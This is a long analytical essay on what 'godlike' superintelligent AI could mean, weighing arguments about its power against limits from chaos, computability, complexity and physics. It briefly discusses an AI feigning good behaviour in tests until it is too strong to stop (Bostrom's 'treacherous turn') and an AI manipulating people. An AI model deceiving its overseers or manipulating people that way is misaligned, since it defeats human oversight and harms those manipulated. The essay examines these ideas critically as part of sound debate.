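
If AI surpasses people at nearly every cognitive task, many writers would call it godlike, but they mean very different things by the word. Some of these claims are much easier to defend than others, and none depends on how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence lasts.

### Three meanings of the word

In the strict sense, a godlike AI would know everything and be able to do anything, like God in Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophy. In the relative sense, people could neither understand nor resist it, but it would still have limits. It would be more like Zeus in Greek myth, who could overpower any mortal but was sometimes fooled by other gods. In the honorific sense, the word only expresses awe, as when Homer calls the mortal Achilles godlike.

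Writers on AI often use "godlike" in the honorific sense. Smith, for example, summarises Dwarkesh Patel as arguing that AI suddenly went from useless to "godlike" at mathematics, meaning that it became extremely good. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay, describes prophecies of a "godlike machine" that will outperform people at every cognitive task in 2027. That is roughly the ordinary definition of superintelligence, so "godlike" only makes the description more dramatic.

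The relative sense combines two claims, that the AI would be hard to resist and that it would be hard to understand, and either can be true without the other. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, recalls that his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger, and reflects that a tiger would have killed him. A tiger is hard to resist because it is strong, not because it is hard to understand. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is far too long for anyone to read, but it has no power over anybody, and a proof checker can confirm that it is correct.

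### From Vinge to Hogarth

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did more than anyone before Kurzweil to popularise the Singularity, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. According to Smith, in most of Vinge's stories about it, AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it reaches a certain level of ability. These stories may be one reason why people still don't separate the claim that the gap would be very short from the claim that superintelligence would be enormously powerful.

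Vinge meant "godlike" in the relative sense. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, people who study superintelligences call their subject applied theology, but the superintelligences can die, and one kills another.

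In *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis estimated that a hand-sized object storing one bit on each atom could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, compared with 10¹⁶ for a human brain. He called such machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and described them as godlike, both in the relative sense and with real reverence. He expected a war between "Cosmists", who would see building artilects as humanity's highest purpose, and "Terrans", who would fear extinction.

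Kurzweil comes closer to the strict sense. In *The Singularity Is Near* he describes evolution as moving towards God, whom he understands as knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love without limit. But he adds that evolution never gets there, because even exponential growth never becomes infinite.

The investor Ian Hogarth brought the phrase "God-like AI" into politics with a Financial Times article in April 2023. He thought the abbreviation AGI failed to convey how much was at stake. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, can transform the world, and might be beyond human control or understanding. This is again the relative sense of "godlike". Two months later, the British government chose him to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI.

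Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in 2021 and announced its return in November 2023, saying that a couple of thousand people were joining him. He described AI systems that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". Their knowledge would be godlike in the strict sense, but he did not say that they could do everything.

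### The argument from people and other animals

The best case for godlike AI rests on a comparison with other species:

1. People dominate other animals because people are more intelligent.
2. Human intelligence is far below the highest level possible.
3. Digital minds have advantages that could take them well beyond the human level.
4. A large enough lead in intelligence would give AI the same kind of dominance over people.
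5. Superintelligence would therefore stand to people roughly as people stand to other animals.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, has defended most of these steps. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to Chollet, an AI researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible. It suggests that many people would agree that intelligence is the "Human Superpower", whatever they think about an intelligence explosion.

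But people needed more than intelligence to become dominant. They had brains much like today's for tens of thousands of years before they had farms, writing or guns. In a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could start making microchips.

Much of the credit therefore belongs to culture, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones learned. This weakens the argument less than it might seem. Other animals have never built up culture on anything like the human scale, probably because they lack the intelligence for it. AI also starts with a great deal of human culture, because developers train it on much of what people have written. But like the chip designers on their island, it would still lack its own factories.

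The claim that there is plenty of room above the human level is easier to defend. Chess and Go programs already play far better than the best humans. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) adds that evolution did not design the brain for science, and that people are very bad at basic scientific skills such as mental arithmetic. Evolution also could not enlarge the brain freely, because a larger brain needs a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. A company can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

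Cegłowski, a critic of the whole idea, accepts this step. He points out that before engines, a person who met a cheetah might have thought nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. He thinks the most intelligent possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as intelligent as people, and that nobody knows how to find out which.

### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power:

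| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds |
| Fast internal processing | Thinking more quickly, or pursuing many lines of thought at once |
| Large memory | Keeping far more in mind and memorising large parts of the internet |
| Independence from any one machine | Moving to a better computer, perhaps without stopping |
| Exact copying | Duplicating an AI with everything it has learned, and pausing or restoring it at will |
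| Sharing experience | Learning directly from what other copies have done |

Sharing experience may be the hardest of these for people to match. Suppose a thousand copies of an AI each spend a month on different legal cases. If they could combine everything they learned, each would end the month with 83 years of experience. A thousand human lawyers would each have a month's experience, plus whatever the others had time to explain. In practice the copies might learn less. Nearly identical copies can pool the changes that learning makes to them, but Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of someone else's actions is not always enough to learn how to make good decisions.

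AI's speed advantage over humans is smaller than a comparison of transistors with neurons suggests. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. But an AI needs an enormous number of switches for each thought. Patel, whom Smith quotes, estimates that today's AI works at about ten times human speed, which would turn a year's work into a little over five weeks.

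Speed alone may also not be enough to produce new kinds of insight. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever have a human insight, and presumably it would not. But a dog cannot write anything down or build on what other dogs have discovered. Human-level AIs could do both, so running millions of them at high speed would be more like speeding up the history of science than speeding up a dog's mind.

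Brains have some advantages of their own. Genewein and colleagues say that analogue computation, which works with continuous signals instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy. They also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people can say very little of what they think, so they have to build deep models of the world and of one another to communicate at all. An AI that exchanges data quickly might not need such models and so might never form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI some of this understanding anyway, though it is unclear whether it gives enough.

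### How far the comparison goes

The step from greater intelligence to dominance is the weakest in the argument. Cegłowski points out that Stephen Hawking could not have forced an unwilling cat into a carrier, or persuaded it to get in, however well he understood it. Einstein could have forced the cat in, but his intelligence would hardly have helped. In the 1930s the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were damaging farmers' crops, but the emus scattered and the army failed.

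These examples show that a more intelligent creature can lose a particular contest, but they are less convincing about whole species. The cat may stay out of the carrier, but people decide what most pet cats eat and whether they breed. Australia's soldiers had relied on guns against the emus. The country did better once it paid hunters a bounty, using a human institution that no emu could understand or oppose. Hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

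People would also have advantages over AI that animals never had over people. They can question an AI, test its answers and use other AIs to check them. They also design its training and can study weaker versions first. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, compares people asking what a godlike AI would do to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans might do to their anthills. People's advantages don't guarantee that they would stay in control, but they make this comparison too pessimistic as a starting point.

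Even if the comparison were exact, it would support only the relative sense of "godlike". People dominate rats, but they cannot rid their cities of them and do not fully understand how a rat's brain works. A superintelligence as far above people as people are above rats would have similar failures. It could be a million times as able as a person and still be finite. Genewein and colleagues note that even AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to cure ageing, copy human minds into computers or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots. Some limits come from mathematics and physics, and others from the time and materials that action requires.

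### Godlike without an explosion

The comparison with animals does not require superintelligence to arrive suddenly. In November 2026 Smith argued that AI could come to look godlike through steady progress, and that debates about AI safety may be wrong to focus on the intelligence explosion.

Ordinary economic growth shows how this could happen. An economy that grows by a steady 2% a year is about 52 times as large after 200 years. By then it may have antibiotics and aircraft, which would have seemed miraculous at the start. AI that improved steadily for several decades could likewise leave people far behind without any single dramatic year. A returns parameter below 1 would therefore be a reason to expect a longer gap, but not by itself a weaker superintelligence. The longer gap might still help people resist AI by giving them more time to study it and build defences.

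In another 2026 essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, Smith writes that AGI or ASI "is certainly here" and yet the world remains much the same. Superintelligence has not arrived by the stricter definitions, so we can infer little from his observation about what it could do. But AI has clearly surpassed people at many difficult tasks, and most people do not see it as godlike.

### Whether the belief is a kind of faith

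Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence is a religion for people who do not believe in God. Its followers imagine building something all-knowing and all-powerful, which will be either benevolent or a devil. He says that, as in many religions, they believe the fate of the world is at stake and say they need money.

He distinguishes an inside view, which examines the arguments, from an outside view, which considers who is making them. Visitors in strange robes might persuade you that a UFO will arrive in two years, and you might find no flaw in their arguments. But if they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, then on the outside view you would be wise not to join them.

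The outside view is a good reason to start with a low probability, since prophecies of the end of the world have a terrible record. But evidence can outweigh a low starting point. A forecast that starts with a 1% chance rises to about 34% after evidence that is fifty times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false.

An argument's resemblance to religion is not evidence for or against it. People hope to escape death and fear judgement, so they would probably attach those feelings to any technology that seemed to offer enough benefit or danger, whether or not it really did. Cegłowski's own talk opens with an example from before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The question sounded like a prophecy of the apocalypse, but the physicists at Los Alamos settled it by calculating how the nuclear reactions would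 behave.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that who benefits from the belief in AGI matters more than whether AGI is coming. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, he regards talk of superintelligence as a strategy for power. He argues that it lets AI companies present themselves as reluctant guardians of a dangerous technology and helps to explain investments such as Microsoft's $13 billion in OpenAI. It also draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by software.

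His suspicion is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. O'Sullivan's more relevant evidence is that, since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. Those failed forecasts bear directly on whether to trust new ones.

The recent record favours the believers, however. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he knows of no decisive argument against it. He thinks the best objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Still, correct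 predictions about mathematics scores do not show that AI will be impossible to resist.

### One scale or many niches

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also uses religious language, but his objection concerns the nature of intelligence. In a 2017 essay, later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, he contrasts two pictures. In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is a single scale that runs from rocks through mice and Einstein to something close to omniscience. In the evolutionary picture, which Hoel prefers, each intelligence suits a small part of the range of possible problems, and getting better at some problems makes it worse at others. He says that the label "deistic" does not refute anything.

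Hoel supports the evolutionary picture with the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. They proved that no method is better than any other on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 1 and a program has to predict the next digit. If 1 and 0 are equally likely to come next, a program that predicts 1 does no better than one that predicts 0. In the real world patterns often continue, so the program that predicts 1 has an advantage.

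Hoel recognises that the theorems give every possibility equal weight, so he relies on a looser principle drawn from evolution. No single organism could tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks a mind that beat every specialist at its own speciality would be just as impossible.

One of Hoel's readers replied that the theorems do not stop people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Nothing can travel faster than light, but machines can be far faster than any animal. Trade-offs between abilities might likewise become severe only far above the human level.

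An AI also doesn't have to do everything with one network. Hoel doubts that a single brain could play perfect Go, tell a funny story and factorise enormous numbers, but a language model can use a Go program for the Go and a calculator for the arithmetic. An organism can't borrow another animal's abilities in this way. In his update, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI equivalent to people in his lifetime, but not AI with the powers of a genie. His objection is strong against AI that is perfect at everything, but much weaker against AI that is better than people at everything people do.

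### What Danaher's comparison gets right

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher draws a religious parallel to one argument about AI. He says he wants to "debug" worries about AI, not ridicule them.

His comparison starts with the problem of evil. If God is good and all-powerful, why does a deer burn to death in a forest fire, where nobody sees it and no good seems to come of it? Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons no human could grasp, so people can't judge whether suffering that seems pointless really is.

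Danaher thinks Bostrom does something similar in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that good behavior in test after test doesn't show that an AI is safe, though developers will naturally conclude that it does. An intelligent AI with harmful goals would also behave well until it was too strong for people to stop, which he calls a treacherous turn. In both cases, human understanding is too limited for people to infer how things are from how they seem.

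Such scepticism is hard to limit to the case it was meant for. A sceptical theist who finds a child bleeding in the woods must accept that rescuing the child might prevent some greater good. Danaher asks how, if an AI can hide its intelligence, anyone knows that a self-driving car is not already doing so. He concludes that either the treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs and Bostrom should revise it, or people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research. He does not choose between the two.

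The parallel is weaker than it looks in one respect. Developers have an ordinary reason to be careful with an AI that may recognise a test, and it does not depend on a theory of infinite minds. Employers similarly know that applicants behave well at job interviews because they want the job.

Danaher's final question, about how likely something must be before it counts as a serious possibility, still stands. He allows that a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe may be enough to take seriously, but not an infinitesimal one. The question matters a great deal for claims about godlike AI. If a believer answers every obstacle a critic points out by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it that people cannot imagine, no evidence could count against the believer. That reply also undermines the believer's own forecasts, because if nobody can understand what such an AI would do, nobody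 can be confident that it would cure every disease or kill everyone. A claim that AI could do some particular thing needs its own support, such as a calculation, a design or an animal that already does it.

### Why a made thing might never be a god

Some religious critics object to the word "godlike". *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, by William Dembski, a philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, compares AGI to the idols that the Bible condemns. In Isaiah 44, a craftsman cuts down a tree, burns part of it for warmth and cooking, then carves the rest into a god and worships it, forgetting that he made it. *Mechanical Theosis* applies the comparison to hardware, since computer code depends on mined minerals much as idols depended on wood and stone.

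The objection applies however capable the machine becomes. Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine that may have been better than he was at some arithmetic, but nobody thought it was a higher kind of being than Pascal. In traditional theology, God is the uncreated source of everything that exists, not merely the most powerful thing in the universe, so a machine would come no closer to being God by becoming more powerful. Dembski compares AI developers to the builders of the Tower of Babel, who wanted to reach heaven but could not have done so however high they built.

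Dembski also argues that AGI is impossible, a separate claim that has become harder to defend as AI has improved. His objection to idolatry could still hold if superintelligence arrived. For anyone who shares his idea of God, it rules out calling a machine God and worshipping it. But the objection gives no reason to expect that people could resist the machine, because people can make something much more powerful than themselves.

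## What no intelligence could know or compute

Strictly speaking, a godlike AI would know everything. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described such a mind in 1814. He wrote that if an intelligence knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to argue that no intelligence in our universe could predict the future with such certainty. Mathematics and physics set other limits, which would apply to a superintelligence as much as to people, but such limits can still be far above anything people can do.

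### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by ε, the error doubles every T days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L. The forecast then lasts for

t = T × log₂(L/ε)

Better instruments make ε smaller, but the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Measuring a thousand times as precisely extends the horizon by log₂ 1,000, or about ten, doubling times. Each further ten requires another thousandfold improvement, so extending it by thirty requires measuring a billion times as precisely.

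Physics eventually prevents any further improvement in prediction. Suppose the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows fivefold at every bounce. If a player initially knows the position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty passes a centimetre after three bounces. Measuring a million times as precisely, to within the width of an atom, extends the forecast to twelve bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know an object's position and speed at the same time, would allow at most about ten more.

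### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The weather is the standard example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather for the time of year. Forecasts have improved since they wrote. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in December 2024, forecasts up to 15 days ahead and beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures its developers tested. It gives probabilities instead of a single prediction, so it can still be useful when nobody can predict the exact weather.

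The formula overstates how far ahead weather can be forecast, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the present weather ten times as precisely would extend useful day-to-day forecasts outside the tropics by five days at most. Their simulations suggested that the forecast range would be limited even with almost perfect measurements and models.

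Nobody knows exactly how far ahead the weather can be forecast. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model to fit what had happened later, and its forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. The adjustments relied on hindsight, so nobody could have made those forecasts at the time. The AI model may also fail to amplify tiny errors as the real atmosphere does. But the result is a reason not to treat two weeks as a proven limit.

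Chaotic systems are still predictable in many ways. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but London will almost certainly be warmer then than in January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find such regularities that people have missed, but add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

### Steering instead of forecasting

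Several commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepted that chaos limits prediction but doubted that it limits power much. People deal with unpredictable weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Someone with a trustworthy superintelligence could likewise ask for plans that do not depend on impossible forecasts.

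Regular correction works far better than a single good measurement. Suppose an error doubles every day. A forecaster who measures once, to within 0.1 units, may be wrong by more than 100 units ten days later. Someone who measures that precisely every day, and can push the system back each time, keeps it within about 0.2 units of its intended course.

Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push can have a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used this to send ISEE-3, a spacecraft with little fuel to spare, past the Moon several times and on to a comet.

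But steering requires continuing contact with the system and a good model of how it responds. It is also harder against opponents. One reader pointed out that people who react quickly can cancel the effects of an early push and can base their decisions on random numbers nobody else can predict.

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely for a long time. This is only mildly reassuring because, as another reader replied, plenty of people are already good at manipulating others without detailed forecasts. If an AI had to keep renewing its influence, though, people might escape it by spending some time away from the AI.

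Another reader objected that Heninger and Johnson conflate two questions, because an AI could be far from omniscient and still have enormous room to surpass people. The reader imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed. No human institution could compete with it, even though it still could not forecast the weather for an afternoon next year.

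### Questions that no program can always answer

Some limits would remain even in a perfectly predictable world. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program, H, could do this. Somebody could then use H to build another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run for ever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run for ever. H would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

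Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, statements they accept without proof. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a program, then there are statements about whole numbers that it neither proves nor disproves. A mathematician can add one of those statements as a new axiom, but the enlarged set will leave others undecided.

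These theorems apply to any superintelligence that a computer could in principle simulate. Genewein and colleagues note that most experts assume a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, including the human brain. The physicist Roger Penrose is a well-known exception, because he thinks consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

Turing's theorem rules out a method for telling whether a program will stop that works for every program, but it does not make any particular program impossible to understand. A program that only counts to ten will obviously stop, and people have settled much harder cases. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which Turing machines with five states and two symbols, a very simple kind of computer, ever stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

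### Hard searches with easy cases

Other problems have answers that a computer could always find in principle, but only by an impossibly long search. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ routes to choose from, close to the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have long believed that no method can solve every large problem of this kind quickly. This is roughly the conjecture that P does not equal NP, where P is the class of problems computers can solve quickly and NP is the class whose solutions they can check quickly.

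Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns the worst cases. Real maps have a lot of structure, which good programs use to rule out almost all the routes without checking them. In 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no tour was shorter. For a map of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, they have found a tour at most 0.05% longer than the best possible, so even a superintelligence could shorten it very little.

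Worst-case limits are often not an obstacle in practice, for similar reasons. The cases people care about may be easier than the worst ones, an approximate answer may be good enough, or there may be another way to reach the same goal. Designers of codes try to base them on problems that are hard in almost every case, so that even a brilliant attacker would have to try an astronomical number of keys. But an attacker who finds a mistake in the software, or persuades somebody to reveal the key, does not need to search.

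The assumed limits may also be in the wrong place. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI's recent work includes candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a standard search problem grows exponentially with their size. Many researchers have relied on it to estimate how hard other problems are.

### Two limits that experts misjudged

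In November 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that settled how fast two of the most common calculations in computing can be done. One is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers and accounts for most of the computation in running a modern AI model. The other is the Fourier transform, which separates a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies.

The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large grid can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller ones, so repeating his method at every size reduces the total to about n^2.81. Researchers spent the next five decades lowering the exponent. Many of them thought the true limit was 2. It cannot be lower, because any method has to produce n² answers, which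 takes at least about n² steps.

As recently as August 2026, the page *Matrix Multiplication* on a website of open problems listed 2 as the conjectured exponent and no proof that ruled it out. The real limit is 9/4, or 2.25. The table shows what the exponents mean for grids with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring the constant factors that also affect real programs.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations |
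|---|---|---|
| 3 | The ordinary method | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | The best method by 2024 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | The limit proved in 2026 | 1 billion |
| 2 | The limit many experts expected | 100 million |

In early October OpenAI proved that matrix multiplication methods with an exponent of 9/4 exist, but did not show how to construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave explicit methods.

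In November OpenAI announced a proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. The proof is by contradiction, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Anyone with a faster method could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was below the minimum size established by a separate proof. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

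Experts had misjudged the Fourier transform in the opposite direction. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n steps for a signal with n measurements, and many researchers thought nobody could do fundamentally better. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026) describes the proof that the limit is about n times the square root of log n. For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the limit is less than a quarter of what experts had thought, again ignoring constant factors. The result applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this problem, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results.

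Experts thought people might one day multiply matrices faster than the true limit allows, and they underestimated how fast Fourier transforms can be computed. A superintelligence could not beat either limit. But before November, a list of things no intelligence could do, based on expert opinion, would have wrongly included a faster Fourier transform.

Researchers also easily mistake the limits of a method for the limits of the problem. They had proved that their main approach to matrix multiplication, even in very general forms, could never get the exponent below about 2.31. OpenAI got below that with a different approach. Maier reports that three mathematicians then proved that the new approach could not go below 9/4. Their proof covered only that approach, so another might have gone lower, but 9/4 turned out to be the limit for every approach.

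Even a proven limit covers only the problem in the proof. Under OpenAI's bound, multiplying two grids of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and columns, takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. But people often want the product of two such grids, A and B, only to apply it to a list of 10,000 numbers. They can instead apply B to the list and then apply A to the result, which takes just 200 million multiplications. This doesn't violate the bound, because it never computes the product of A and B.

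### How much room physics leaves

Physics limits every computer, whatever program it runs. Landauer's principle sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, and Bremermann's limit sets the most information that a given mass can process in a second. The Bekenstein bound sets the most information that a region of given size and energy can hold. Nothing can carry a signal faster than light.

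The table compares these limits with present hardware. The figures for energy and speed are rough. They assume that an AI chip weighs about a kilogram with its housing, uses a kilowatt and does two million billion operations a second, and that each operation erases about a thousand bits.

| Limit | What physics allows | Present hardware | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer (energy) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, at room temperature | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per bit | 170,000× |
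| Bremermann (speed) | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram | 2 × 10¹⁸ bits a second per kilogram | 7 × 10³¹× |
| Bekenstein (storage) | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits in a one-kilogram ball 20 cm across | 10¹⁵ bits in a large solid-state drive | About 10²⁷× |
| Speed of light | 300,000 km a second | 200,000 km a second in optical fibre | 1.5× |

Nobody expects to build a computer anywhere near Bremermann's limit. It would have to use all the energy in its own mass, so it would resemble a contained nuclear explosion. If Hugo de Garis's hand-sized artilect weighed a kilogram, its 10⁴⁰ operations a second would be about one ten-billionth of the limit.

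Engineers will meet the limits of particular technologies much sooner. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that today's kind of chip could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach that point in about 15 years and Landauer's limit in about 35. Even Landauer's limit might not be final, because it applies only to erasing information, and a computer could in principle do most of its work without erasing any.

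Even at the speed of light, a signal takes 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world along the surface, and a chip running at three billion cycles a second completes 200 million cycles in that time. An AI spread around the planet would therefore have to do most of its thinking locally. But a machine the size of a small country could exchange signals between its most distant parts as quickly as a brain does. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

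These limits leave plenty of room for superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can easily infer from them which particular feats it could manage.

### The best possible learner

There is also a theoretical limit on how much any intelligence can learn from a given amount of evidence. AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter developed, describes an ideal agent that learns as it acts. By definition, it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It works as follows:

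1. AIXI starts with every world that a computer could simulate as a possible explanation of what it will observe. It gives simpler worlds more weight, as Legg and Hutter's measure does.
2. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours the worlds that made the observation most likely.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the long run, averaged across all the worlds that remain possible.

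The third step makes AIXI explore when it expects the information to be useful and stop when it knows enough. No other agent does better on average over all these worlds, although an agent specialized for one world can do better there.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out its calculation exactly. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computation, but the simplest ones need extremely fast-growing amounts of it to keep improving steadily. In the original theory, AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI, so it cannot correctly represent itself or another agent like it. Researchers have recently extended the theory to deal with this.

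Even AIXI has to learn from evidence. If a billion explanations are equally likely and each observation has only two possible outcomes, an ideal learner needs about 30 observations to find the right one, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. If one of two identical doors hides a fatal drop and AIXI has no evidence about which, it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door, like anyone else. In a chaotic world, it would give the best possible probabilities for next year's weather, but not a certain forecast.

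However, reaching a conclusion may require far less evidence than people use. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Three frames can contain millions of bits, so the amount of data alone doesn't rule this out. But on Earth, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are only about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. The superintelligence might think of general relativity but would need better measurements to find out whether the theory was true.

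### Whether the limits are near the human level

People may be so far below these limits that the limits hardly matter for the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The opposite view is that the world is so unpredictable that a much more intelligent AI would gain little over a clever person, because it would have to consider exponentially more possibilities and take exponentially more measurements the further ahead it looked. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason why people should be close to them.

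Sotala's best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. Ordinary volunteers predicted world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The organisers used Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters, or superforecasters, scored 0.25, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 65%. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to 57%. The superforecasters' score improved to 0.07 in the second year, equivalent to 81%, though the questions were not the same.

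The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. If chaos had been the main obstacle, and errors had doubled every ten days, for example, looking three times as far ahead would have required information about a million times as precise. The superforecasters had no such advantage, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Most of their lead must have come from using similar information better, and an AI might go further in the same way.

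This evidence covers only forecasts of up to about a year. Tetlock found that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance after three to five years. A superintelligence might extend that horizon, but nobody knows by how much. Even if it failed to predict an event, it could still forecast the consequences well. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but Tetlock thinks they could have predicted much of what followed, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

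How predictable a subject is also depends on who is studying it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories and instruments. Individual behaviour may become more predictable in the same way. Sotala cites a study in which a fairly simple program judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends did.

Human thinking also has severe limits unrelated to chaos. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, someone who imagines how a situation will develop can usually keep track of only about three causes and six steps. Computer models already handle tens of thousands of variables. More variables do not guarantee a better forecast. An economics professor predicted Poland's move to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. But he did not foresee that the government would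 be more cautious about closing unproductive factories than it had promised. An AI could add that factor to its model without having to drop another.

A long-running American study of exceptionally able young people suggests that the benefits of intelligence do not run out near the top of the human range. About 1% of the general population had earned a patent. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter had earned one, as had 19% of a group selected at a level of one in 10,000. Some of the difference may come from better schools and contacts, and the study cannot show what happens beyond the human range.

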